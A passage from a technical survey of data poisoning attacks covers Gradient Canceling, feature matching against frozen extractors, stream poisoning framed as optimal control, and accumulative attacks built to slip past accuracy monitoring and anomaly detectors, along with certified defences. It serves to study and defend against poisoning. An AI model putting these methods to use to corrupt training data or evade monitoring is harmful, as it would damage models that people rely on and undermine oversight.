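The advantage mostly disappears at realistic budgets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this attack with the KKT, min-max and influence attacks in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, using 3% poison and no defences. The four attacks usually performed similarly, but results varied greatly between datasets. For an SVM, the strongest attack added less than 4 percentage points of error on MNIST 1–7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. Their theoretical results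 suggest that datasets differ because linear classifiers resist poisoning better when the classes are far apart and vary little, and when the set of feasible poison points is small.

### Filters and nonconvex models

The 2020 experiments did not include data sanitization. A filter that shrinks the feasible set can reduce the largest loss gap and raise the number of points required. In the regression example, removing points with v outside [−1, 1] cuts the most that one point can contribute from 4 to 2. The lower bound rises to 2.5, so the attacker needs at least three points instead of two. But if the filter depends on the poison, the feasible set changes during the attack and the convergence theorem no longer applies directly.

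The theorem also requires a convex training loss. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) proves convergence for a different method, semi-derivative descent, in the setting of intelligent transportation systems. Its proof assumes that the learner's problem has a unique solution and that this solution changes at a limited rate as the data change. Deep networks generally lack a unique solution.

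Suya and colleagues tried their attack on a small neural network trained on MNIST 1–7, aiming to make it misclassify 1s. The loss gap fell quickly, but accuracy on the 1s dropped by less than 2%, even when the poison amounted to 55% of the clean data. The attack worked only after they restricted the poison to real images of 7s labelled as 1s, trained on the whole dataset at once instead of in batches, and started every model from the same initial weights. It then did much more damage than random label flips.

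The results varied widely when the victim started from different weights, but the attack still did better than label flips. On convolutional networks, the loss gap closed smoothly while accuracy rose and fell erratically.

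## Holding a neural network at chosen bad parameters

The point-by-point attack retrains the model after every addition, and its convergence guarantee covers only convex learners. In 2023, Lu and colleagues applied the idea behind the KKT attack, canceling the clean gradient at target parameters, to neural networks. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, takes a set of damaged parameters and optimizes the poison until the training gradient there is close to zero. Gradient descent would then stay at those parameters if it reached them.

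### The objective

Let g be the average gradient of the n clean points at the target θ̄. The attack is

minimize ½‖g + (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ̄, z)‖² over εn poisoned points z in F.

The attacker computes g once, then moves randomly chosen clean points by gradient descent, returning any point that leaves the feasible set F to it. Each step multiplies the mixed derivative by the gradient that remains, which takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. The attack needs no retraining or linear solve. In their experiments, Lu and colleagues changed the inputs but not the labels.

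In the regression example with a target slope of 0, suppose the attacker starts with two copies of (2, 2) and can change only u. The attack moves both copies to (−1.25, 2), where their combined gradient cancels the clean gradient of −5.

Gradient matching, the method used in *Witches' Brew*, usually aligns only the direction of the poison's gradient with that of a harmful gradient. Gradient Canceling also has to match the length, which is difficult with little poison. With 3% poison, the average poisoned gradient must be about 33 times as long as the average clean gradient at the target parameters.

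### Producing the damaged parameters

Lu and colleagues produce their targets with GradPC, a 2020 method that overwrites a trained model's parameters. It moves them along the gradient that raises the loss, within a limit on the relative size of the change. Changing parameters directly can do far more damage than earlier poisoning attacks did. With 3% poison, one such attack, TGDA, changed the parameters of an MNIST convolutional network by 74% and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. GradPC, with a 50% limit on the change, lowered it by 24.8 points.

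Even more damaging targets may exist. When the limit was 10%, random changes lowered the same network's accuracy by 27 points, while GradPC lowered it by less than half a point.

Larger changes to the parameters generally do more damage but are harder to reproduce with poison. Lu and colleagues therefore generate several targets, estimate how much poison each one needs, and run Gradient Canceling with about that much. They discard targets for which the objective stays above a tenth of its starting value, then choose the remaining target that lowers validation accuracy the most.

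### The minimum share of poison

Some targets need more poison than the attacker has. If h is the average gradient of the poisoned points, an exact match requires g + εh = 0. Taking the dot product with θ̄ gives

θ̄·g + ε θ̄·h = 0.

If θ̄·g is positive, the clean data pulls the parameters towards zero, so the poison must push them outward. Suppose no valid point can make θ̄·h lower than −B. The attacker then needs

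ε ≥ (θ̄·g)/B.

For logistic regression, B is the limit of about 0.28 given in the previous section. For squared error with unrestricted data, B is infinite, which explains the arbitrarily small budgets mentioned there. Limits on the inputs and responses make B finite.

Lu and colleagues give a small example with two positive points at x = −1 and x = 1 and a negative point at x = 0. Logistic regression trained on these points has a slope of 0 and predicts a 67% chance of "positive" everywhere. A target with twice the intercept predicts 80%. Both models classify every point as positive, but reaching the target requires about two-thirds as much poison as clean data. At the target, the average clean gradient for the intercept is 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13. Multiplying this by the target's intercept, 1.39, and dividing by 0.28 gives the two-thirds threshold.

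B increases with the number of classes, from about 1.10 for ten classes to about 3.15 for 200. In a neural network, the condition applies to the last layer. It is necessary but not sufficient, because the poison must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers.

For datasets with many classes, Lu and colleagues still report thresholds calculated with the two-class value of B, which they found more informative. The proven minimums are about a quarter of the reported thresholds for ten classes and an eleventh for TinyImageNet, which has 200. The reported thresholds are not strict minimums. In one of their tests, TGDA had produced a logistic regression model with poison equal to 100% of the clean data, but the two-class formula gave that model a threshold of 233%.

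### Results in 2023

The table shows drops in test accuracy in percentage points after retraining from scratch. Budgets and thresholds are percentages of the clean training set.

| Data and learner | Drop at the target | Reported threshold | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
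| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

With 3% poison, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy two to nine times as much as TGDA did. Gradient matching, adapted to lower overall accuracy, caused drops of 2.0 to 6.0 points. When the budget equalled the reported threshold, Gradient Canceling caused an accuracy drop within two points of the target parameters' drop in every case.

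The thresholds limit how closely training can approach a particular target, but they don't limit the damage. For logistic regression, 10% poison caused most of the target's accuracy drop, although reaching the target provably requires at least about 29%.

An attacker can also choose a less confident target. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged. For logistic regression, this lowered the reported threshold from 115% to 54% and, with 3% poison, raised the accuracy drop from 23.0 to 44.1 points. The same change raised the drop for the convolutional network from 9.6 to 12.0 points.

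### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A zero gradient means that training has finished for logistic regression, but not necessarily for a neural network. Suppose the regression model's slope is a product of two parameters, θ = ab, as in a tiny two-layer network. The clean training loss is then 2.5(ab − 1)², and its gradient is zero at a = b = 0. An attacker who chooses this target has no gradient to cancel, so Gradient Canceling succeeds without any poison. But the target is a saddle point, and the loss falls if a and b increase together. Training that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, with the correct slope.

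Training can also fail to reach a target that is a true minimum. In the two-feature regression on clean data, for example, gradient descent leaves θ₂ at its starting value, so it can reach the minimum at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3 only if θ₂ starts at 3.

Lu and colleagues note that an attack could add requirements on curvature or stability, but theirs does not. Because they retrain every victim from scratch, the accuracy drops in the table are real training outcomes, but these drops do not show that training reached the target. With the halved logistic regression target and a 100% budget, accuracy fell by 79.6 points, more than the target's own drop of 70.9, so training must have ended at a different model. The evaluation also used the same random seed for every attack, so it does not show how much results depend on initialization.

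### The effect of valid pixel ranges

On CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 13.7 points in the original experiment with 3% poison, but by less than 1 point in the 2025 test with 2.5% poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their limit on pixel values.

This explanation is plausible because a small amount of poison needs very large gradients, and enlarging the inputs is an easy way to produce them.

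The 2023 MNIST experiments only partly support the explanation. With a 3% budget, clipping the poison to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy drop from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network. The two studies' results differ much more on CIFAR-10, but their networks and training procedures also differed, and Lu and colleagues do not report a clipped version of the CIFAR-10 attack. The pixel limit is probably the main cause, but neither study isolates its effect.

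The 2025 attacker replaced images instead of adding them, but this cannot explain the weaker result, because replacing random clean images in the MNIST tests made the attack stronger, by at most 0.25 points.

Clipping also made the poison harder to filter out. With 3% poison, Sever restored 10 points of logistic regression's accuracy when the poison was unclipped, but only 1.6 points when it was clipped.

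### Pre-trained feature extractors

Many developers start with a feature extractor, a network already trained to turn images into numerical features. They freeze it and train only a linear classifier on its outputs. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can add images to the classifier's training data but cannot change the extractor.

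The inner problem is now convex, so a zero gradient is enough to hold the classifier at the target. The difficulty is finding valid images that the frozen network maps to the required features.

Feature matching divides this problem into three stages. The attacker first damages the linear classifier with GradPC, then uses Gradient Canceling to find poisoned features ζ, and finally looks for an image x that produces each one:

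minimize (γ/2)‖f(x) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖x − x₀‖².

Here, f is the extractor, and x₀ is the clean image whose features are closest to ζ. The weight γ controls how closely the features must match, and β controls how much the image may change.

Lu and colleagues tested two settings on CIFAR-10. In the first, which they call fine-tuning, the extractor had learned from the same images without labels, and clean accuracy was 89.7%. In the second, transfer learning, it had learned from ImageNet, and clean accuracy was 93.0%. The table shows how much accuracy fell with 3% poison. The limited version of Gradient Canceling clips pixel values and penalizes differences from the original images.

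| Attack | Fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, no limits | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient Canceling, with limits | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | Not tested | 7.2 |

Without limits on their values, the poisoned images were noise with values about 100 times the normal size for fine-tuning and 290 times for transfer learning. The third row assumes an unrealistic attacker who can bypass the extractor, but it shows that damaging features exist. For fine-tuning, these features were only slightly larger than normal ones, yet no tested method found valid images that reproduced them exactly.

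A smaller β makes feature matching stronger but easier to detect. With β = 0.05, feature matching lowered fine-tuning accuracy by 14.4 points, but the images were visibly noisy and their values were about 5.5 times the normal size.

Lu (2025) concludes in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* that large differences between the pre-training data and the new task can significantly increase vulnerability. The 21.5-point drop is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because about 12% of the poisoned images in that attack had abnormal pixel values. Removing them reduced the drop to 7.2 points, close to the 6.3 for fine-tuning. The two settings also used different networks and pre-training methods, so the change of dataset may not explain the remaining difference.

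Error-Min, the attack that perturbs every training image, also did less damage when the feature extractor was frozen. It lowered accuracy in the fine-tuning setting from 89.7% to 82.2%, while a network trained from scratch on the perturbed images reached only 19.9%.

### Reconstructing data from malicious gradients

An attacker who can intervene throughout training does not need a target where the gradient is zero. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the model's current parameters and adds poisoned points to every training batch. The attacker cannot see the clean batch but has other data from the same distribution.

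At each step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient and searches for images whose training gradient matches it as closely as possible. The technique comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct training images from their gradients. In those attacks, the gradient came from a real image, but a malicious gradient may not correspond to any valid image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, while the gradient has one for each of the 1.6 million parameters in the convolutional network used in the main experiments.

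This setting allows a direct comparison with gradient attacks, in which a participant in distributed training sends an arbitrary gradient instead of data. When the learner averaged the gradients, attacks with a 1% share of each batch reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. This happened with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update.

The data attacks were less reliable. With stochastic gradient descent and 1% poison, the strongest attack made three of four training runs diverge, even though every image had valid pixel values. This attack imitates a gradient attack called Little is Enough, which shifts each coordinate of the average clean gradient by a multiple of its standard deviation. Two other attacks, which aimed to reverse the average gradient or make it perpendicular to the clean one, only slowed training slightly with the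 same amount of poison.

With Adam, none of the data attacks reduced the convolutional network to random guessing. Even with 20% poison, its best validation accuracy fell only from 67% to about 61–63%, although the network took 17 to 34 epochs to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. A small vision transformer trained with Adam did fall to random guessing at higher poison levels. Multi-Krum, a defence that averages only gradients close to one another, generally made training more robust, but the Little is Enough attack sometimes succeeded against it with 5% poison.

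Restricting the images further, for example to small changes to real ones, weakened the attack. Stopping training early limited the damage. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, because the attacker needs the current parameters and a chance to add new poison at every step. They propose testing attackers who estimate the parameters with a surrogate model or intervene less often.

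## Poisoning a learner that trains on a stream, as optimal control

Many spam filters and recommendation systems keep learning from new data while people use them. They receive data one point at a time or in small batches and update their parameters after each point or batch. An attacker who can see the current model can choose each poisoned point in response to it, as in the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues. Poisoning then becomes an optimal control problem, in which a controller steers a changing system through a series of actions.

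### The learner as a controlled system

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, translates poisoning into the terms of control theory.

| Control theory | Poisoning a stream | Regression example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current parameters θₜ | The slope |
| Action | The point zₜ that the learner receives | (u, v) |
| Dynamics | The learner's update rule f | θ − 0.1u(uθ − v) |
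| Running cost g | Effort of altering a point | Size of the change to v |
| Terminal cost G | Low when the final model is bad | −2.5(θ − 1)² |

With k points to come, the attacker's problem is

minimize G(θₖ) + Σ g(θₜ, zₜ) over the points z₀, …, zₖ₋₁,

subject to θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ).

An attacker who wants the model to perform badly throughout the stream can also put the damage into the running cost.

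In the regression example with a step size of 0.1, suppose the slope starts at 1 and the attacker sends (2, −2) twice. The gradient on that point is 4(θ + 1), so the slope falls by 0.8 to 0.2, and then by 0.48 to −0.28. The second point moves the slope less because the slope is already closer to −1, where the line fits the poison exactly. The outer loss rises to 1.60 and then to 4.10.

### When the greedy choice is best

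A greedy attacker picks whichever point does the most damage at the next update. If effort costs nothing and u and v lie between −2 and 2, this is the best possible strategy in the regression example. The slope after a point (u, v) is

(1 − 0.1u²)θ + 0.1uv.

The multiplier of θ is at least 0.6, so a lower slope now leads to a lower slope later, whatever point comes next. The attacker therefore gets the lowest final slope by choosing the point that gives the lowest slope at each update. Pushing the slope above 1 does much less damage, since one point can raise it only to 1.1.

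This argument depends on the step size. At 0.3, a point with u = 2 would have a multiplier of −0.2, so a lower slope now could mean a higher one later.

### Effort and the Bellman equation

Greedy choice can fail when effort counts against the attacker. Suppose every point in the stream is (2, 2), and the attacker can replace it with (2, −2) at an effort of 2. After each update, the attacker gains the outer loss. Starting from a slope of 1, a replacement gains 1.60 but takes an effort of 2, so a greedy attacker leaves the point unchanged and faces the same choice at the next one.

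The Bellman equation takes later gains into account. Let Vⱼ(θ) be the most the attacker can still gain, net of effort, with j points left. Then V₀ = 0 and

Vⱼ(θ) = max over z of [r(θ, z) + Vⱼ₋₁(f(θ, z))],

where r is the damage after the next update minus the effort.

With one point left and a slope of 1, the attacker's best choice is to do nothing, so V₁(1) = 0. At a slope of 0.2, replacing the point gains 4.10 − 2 = 2.10 and leaving it alone gains 0.58, so V₁(0.2) = 2.10. With two points left and a slope of 1, replacing the first moves the slope to 0.2 and gains 1.60 − 2 + 2.10 = 1.70 in total, while leaving it alone gains nothing. The attacker should accept a loss of 0.40 on the first point because replacing it makes the second replacement more damaging.

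Solving the equation gives a policy, a rule for choosing the next point at any parameter values the learner might reach. But solving it requires computing V at all those values, which is impractical for a model with many parameters.

### The maximum principle and sequential teaching

The Pontryagin maximum principle applies to only one path through the parameter space at a time. It assigns each moment on the path a vector p, the co-state, which is the rate at which the remaining cost changes with the current parameters. On an optimal path, each action must minimize the immediate cost plus the dot product of p and the parameter movement the action causes. The principle holds in this form for continuous time, which approximates training with very small steps.

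The co-state is the continuous-time version of the vector that reverse differentiation carries backwards through training. For the two poisoned points above, the derivative of the outer loss is −6.4 with respect to the final slope and 0.6 · (−6.4) = −3.84 with respect to the slope before it. Both are negative, so the attacker should push the slope down at both updates. Only the sign matters here because there is one parameter, but with several parameters the derivatives can point in a direction that brings little progress now and is useful later.

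*An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) compared planned and greedy sequences of training examples. The goal was to move a linear regression from given parameters to a target in as few steps as possible. The learner used gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and the teacher could choose any input of length at most 1 and any response between −1 and 1. Moving the parameters from (0, 1) to (1, 0) took 151 steps with the planned sequence and 219 with the greedy one. The table shows a second set of tasks, each twice as large as the one before. The straight-line method always moves the parameters directly towards the target.

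| Scale of task | Planned | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| 2 | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| 4 | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| 8 | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The greedy teacher quickly moves the learner close to the target, but leaves it at parameters from which every further step is short. This learner can shrink its parameters quickly but enlarge them only slowly, so the planned path avoids shrinking them too far.

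The endpoints printed for these tasks probably have a and 2a swapped. Lessard and colleagues list the tasks as running from (0, a) to (2a, 0), but their update rule lets the squared length of the parameters grow by only about 0.005 per step, so even the smallest task would take about 600 steps. The reported step counts fit tasks from (0, 2a) to (a, 0).

They also prove that, in continuous time, some optimal path always lies in a two-dimensional plane, however many parameters the model has. This makes planning much easier, but the result is specific to this learner and to a teacher who controls every example. The maximum principle is only a necessary condition for optimality. In one task, two paths satisfied it, but one took longer than the other.

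A precomputed sequence also has a practical weakness, because small numerical errors accumulate and the learner drifts off the planned path. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (2020) uses the same formulation for a harmless purpose. Its terminal cost is the learner's error on test words, and its running cost is the difficulty of each example, which the paper treats as constant in its experiments.

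### Where in the stream to attack

An attacker with a limited budget also has to decide which points to alter. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can change a fixed number of its points. The semi-online attacker tries to damage only the final model, while the fully online attacker tries to maximize the total damage over all the models produced during training.

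Both attackers compute gradients by reverse differentiation through the updates. Instead of maximizing the loss on validation data, they minimize it on the same data with flipped labels, because direct maximization can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label. Wang and Chaudhuri compare three ways of choosing positions:

- The incremental attack repeatedly alters the point with the largest gradient.
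- The interval attack tries blocks of consecutive points and keeps the best block.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters points at the start, then others at regular intervals.

The learner was an online logistic regression that saw a stream of 400 points from one of four two-class datasets. It had already trained on other clean data, and its accuracy without poison was above 90%. The incremental and interval attacks generally worked best against the final model, and teach-and-reinforce worked best against the whole sequence of models. The best stream attack did more damage than label flips or a batch attack whose points were placed at random positions in the stream. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the batch attack, which was designed to add points rather than replace them.

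The best positions to poison depended on the learning rate. With a constant or slowly decaying rate, the incremental and interval attacks on the final model mostly altered points near the end of the stream. In the regression example, each later point with u = 2 multiplies the effect of earlier poison by 0.6, so 8% of it remains after five such points. With a rate proportional to 1/t, both attacks concentrated on the start. On the digits 1 and 7, that rate fell from about 0.25 at the first point to 0.0006 at the last, so late points could hardly change the model.

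All three attacks were most effective against the rapidly decaying learning rate. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that learners should avoid models that depend heavily on a few points, for example by averaging the parameters over the second half of the stream so far. They did not test this defence.

The assumption that the attacker knows the whole stream is strong. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) keeps it for the semi-online attacker but drops it for the fully online attacker, who sees only the data up to the present and can add poison only at positions fixed in advance.

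### Planning without knowing the future

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume the attacker knows the learner's update rule but not the future data or the distribution it comes from. At each step, the attacker sees the next clean point and may alter it. The running cost combines the size of the alteration with a measure of how far the model is from the attacker's goal, and later costs count for slightly less.

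Their main method is model-predictive control. The attacker draws a possible future stream from the data seen so far, plans alterations for the next h points, and makes only the first. When the next point arrives, the attacker plans again. Their alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on simulated streams to choose the alteration. This takes longer to set up but requires no planning during the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to know the formula for the update rule, as long as they can run it.

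In a small test, the learner grouped points from two bell-shaped clusters centred at −1 and 1. Its estimated centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to move them outwards to −3 and 3. The table shows the attacker's total cost over 500 points.

| Attack | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Model-predictive control, 100 points ahead | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
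| Planning with the future known | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future raised the attacker's cost by less than 1%, while failing to plan almost tripled it. As in the two-point example, the planning attackers made large changes early and needed only small ones later to hold the centres in place.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten tests on real data, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. In the seven tests with a horizon of 80 points, model-predictive control matched the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, limits on computing time cut the horizon to 20 points, and reinforcement learning did better than model-predictive control. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack. For logistic regression, this is partly because the cost, as printed, is computed on the model before the update, so a greedy attacker has no reason to alter anything.

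These attackers could alter every point, and their targets were random parameters, so the tests do not show how much an attacker that plans ahead could reduce accuracy with a small budget.

The theory behind the method is also weaker than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues prove that the extra cost of not knowing the distribution is at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²,

where C is the highest possible cost per step, ε is the error in the estimated distribution, and γ is the factor that discounts later costs. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this is 9,900Cε. But no attack can cost more than 100C in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. Their finite-sample version would need more than 13,000 observations for each distinct item in the data, and the attacker in the real-data tests had 1,000 in all before the attack and saw at most 300 more during it.

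### Attacks that build up unnoticed

An operator who monitors accuracy may stop training when it begins to fall. To avoid this, the attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) delays the damage. For many updates, the attacker keeps accuracy roughly constant while making the model sensitive to one particular batch, the trigger. A single update on that batch then causes the drop in accuracy.

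For a small learning rate β, an update on the trigger changes the validation loss by about

−β∇L(V, θ) · ∇L(trigger, θ).

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the update helps. In the accumulative phase, the attacker alters the training batches to make this product as low as possible while keeping each poisoned gradient similar to the clean one, so that training still appears normal.

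Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 83.4% accuracy, then slightly altered the images in later batches. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in the single update on a poisoned trigger.

| Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Trigger alone | Trigger after accumulative phase |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 16/255 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
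| 0.1 | 2.9 | 11.0 |

The accumulative phase itself lowered accuracy by only two to three points. Some versions of the attack did more damage, but they also raised the learner's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

The paper's headline result, a fall in accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% after one update, comes from a different setting. It simulates federated learning, in which many devices send gradients to a shared model, and the attacker alters the gradients directly, so the result isn't evidence of what altered images can do. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy immediately after the trigger, so their results don't show how quickly the model would recover on clean data.

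Each altered batch can look fairly normal because the preparation is spread over many updates. In tests of this attack, the accumulative samples passed four anomaly detectors more easily than ordinary poison did. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) looks for such attacks by examining how the model behaves during training.

### Certificates against an adaptive attacker

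Certificates for batch learning, such as those of Steinhardt and colleagues, assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses the control formulation to bound the damage from an attacker who watches the model and adapts. Each arriving point is poisoned with a fixed probability, in which case the attacker can choose any point in a feasible set.

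The bound uses a function W of the parameters, which the defender may choose in any way. Suppose that for every θ and every feasible poisoned point,

(expected W after the update) + (loss at θ) − W(θ) ≤ c.

The rises and falls in W average out in the long run, so the average loss is at most c whatever the attacker's policy. The defender looks for the W that gives the lowest c. W plays the same role as V in the Bellman equation, but it doesn't have to be the exact solution, because a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

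The regression example has an exact certificate. Let the stream deliver (2, 2) with probability 0.9, and otherwise let the attacker choose the response at u = 2 from between −2 and 2. Let d = 1 − θ. With a step size of 0.1, a clean point changes d to 0.6d, and the point (2, −2) changes it to 0.6d + 0.8. Choose

W = 3.906d² + 0.9375d.

If the attacker sends (2, −2), the left side of the inequality is 0.325 for every d, and any other response makes it smaller. So no policy can raise the average outer loss above 0.325, and always sending (2, −2) reaches that value.

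A batch learner trained on the same mixture would end with a slope of 0.8 and an outer loss of 0.1. The stream learner does worse because each poisoned point makes its slope jump. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the certificate to about 0.12, but also makes the model adapt more slowly to genuine changes in the data.

Bose and colleagues choose the learner's settings by weighing its clean loss against its certificate. A defender doesn't know the distribution of a future stream, so Bose and colleagues average over related tasks. For classifying the digits 1 and 7, for example, they chose the learning rate and regularization on other pairs of digits. With 1–5% poison on three image datasets, none of the three attacks they tried exceeded the certificate. Two of the attacks follow the gradient of the current damage without planning ahead, so the gap between attack and certificate may reflect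 weak attacks as well as a loose bound. They also certified a linear model that predicts human ratings of chatbot answers, and found that badly chosen settings made it vulnerable.

The paper reports that adding random noise to the updates reduced the error under attack when estimating a 20-dimensional mean. This is hard to explain, because under the paper's update rule, independent noise should only increase the squared error, and the printed certificate also rises with the amount of noise.

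The certificates cover linear models and mean estimation, not deep networks. They also assume that the poisoned points are selected at random, so they do not cover Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, who chooses the positions.

### Batch training as a controlled system

Zhu treats batch poisoning as a one-step control problem. The action is the whole training set, the dynamics are the complete training run, and the problem is equivalent to the bilevel one. Control theory has few methods for this version because the field mostly concerns systems that change over many steps.

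But batch training is also a series of updates, so an attacker can treat each update as one step of the system. Unlike a stream attacker, a batch attacker has to choose the poison before training and cannot change it afterwards. In the three-step example of reverse differentiation, the updates contributed 0.09, 0.28 and 0.76 to the hypergradient. A stream attacker could use these as three separate gradients and send a different point at each update, but a batch attacker has one point for all three updates and has to follow their sum, 1.12. Unrolling is therefore optimal control with an action that stays constant over time.

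## The same mathematics in hyperparameter tuning and dataset distillation

The outer variable in the hypergradient formula can be any quantity that affects training, not only a poisoned point. Several fields solve the same nested problem for harmless purposes.

| Task | Outer variable | Inner problem | Outer objective | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Poisoned points | Train on clean and poisoned data | Loss on clean validation data | Maximize |
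| Hyperparameter optimization | Settings such as a penalty weight λ | Train with those settings | Loss on validation data | Minimize |
| Dataset distillation | A few synthetic points | Train on the synthetic points alone | Loss on the original training data | Minimize |
| Data selection | A weight or count for each available point | Train on the weighted data | Loss on validation data | Minimize |

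Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples that train a model almost as well. Data selection is the choice of which available examples to use, and how often. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) treats selection as a bilevel problem and approximates the hypergradient by differentiating through a single training step.

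### From a poisoned point to a penalty

To tune a ridge penalty in the regression example, remove the poisoned point and add (λ/2)θ² to the training loss. The training gradient is then 5(θ − 1) + λθ, so the Hessian is 5 + λ and the mixed derivative with respect to λ is θ. At λ = 0 the slope is 1, and the implicit formula gives

dθ/dλ = −H⁻¹M = −1/5 = −0.2.

Retraining with λ = 0.1 lowers the slope to 0.98, as this predicts.

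Suppose the validation points are (1, 0.8) and (2, 1.6), so a slope of 0.8 is best. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to the slope is 5(1 − 0.8) = 1, and the hypergradient is −0.2. The tuner therefore raises λ and stops at 1.25, where the slope is 0.8.

The formula also applies to data selection. If we use the original validation points and give the poisoned point (2, −2) a weight w in the training loss, the hypergradient with respect to w is about 2.2 at w = 1. Someone selecting data would therefore reduce w to lower the validation loss, while a poisoner would add more copies of the point to raise it.

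### How the methods moved between fields

Bengio's *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* appeared in 2000, twelve years before the SVM attack. Back-gradient optimization was also adapted to poisoning from hyperparameter tuning. MetaPoison's short unrolls came from meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks.

Methods for computing implicit gradients also carried over from one problem to another. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine et al., 2020) approximated the inverse Hessian with a short series, like Koh and Liang's for influence functions. Liao and colleagues replaced such series with KFAC, partly because KFAC had worked for influence functions in language models, and then tested their method on poisoning.

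### Distilling a training set

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, looked for synthetic images that would train a network in very few steps. If R is the original data, S the synthetic data and θ₀ the starting parameters, the one-step version is

minimize L(R, θ₀ − η∇J(S, θ₀)) over S and the learning rate η.

When there were several steps, they differentiated through the whole sequence with back-gradient optimization. The table shows test accuracy with 100 training images, ten per class.

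| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled for one known starting network | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Distilled for random starting networks | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Real images chosen at random | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| Full training set | about 99% | about 80% |

The distilled images work much better when the distiller knows the starting network. In the regression example, one step with η = 0.1 on the point (1, 10) turns θ₀ into 0.9θ₀ + 1. This gives the correct slope of 1 from a start of 0, but 1.9 from a start of 1. The point (2, 2) with η = 0.25 gives a slope of 1 from any start, because the step cancels θ₀. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear regression with D independent features needs at least D distilled points to reach the correct solution from any start in one step.

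On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier using 100 cluster centres reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for images distilled to train randomly initialised networks.

The 2018 paper also presented distilled data as an attack. The attacker replaces the outer objective with one that is low when the network mistakes one class for another but still classifies everything else correctly. One training step on the resulting images then corrupts a well-trained network. The attacker optimizes the images on 2,000 trained networks and does not need to know the victim's exact parameters.

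*A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) cites this experiment as showing that distillation makes poisoning more effective, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the distilled images changed predictions for the attacked class far more often than mislabelled real images did, but on MNIST some of the simpler alternatives worked about as well. The attack optimizes the victim's learning rate along with the images, and a real poisoner seldom controls that rate.

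### Gradient matching

A distiller can avoid differentiating through training by matching gradients instead. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen introduced this method in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (2020). The problem becomes

minimize Σ D(∇J(S, θₜ), ∇J(R, θₜ)) over S,

where D measures the difference between two gradients and the sum covers parameters θₜ from different stages of training.

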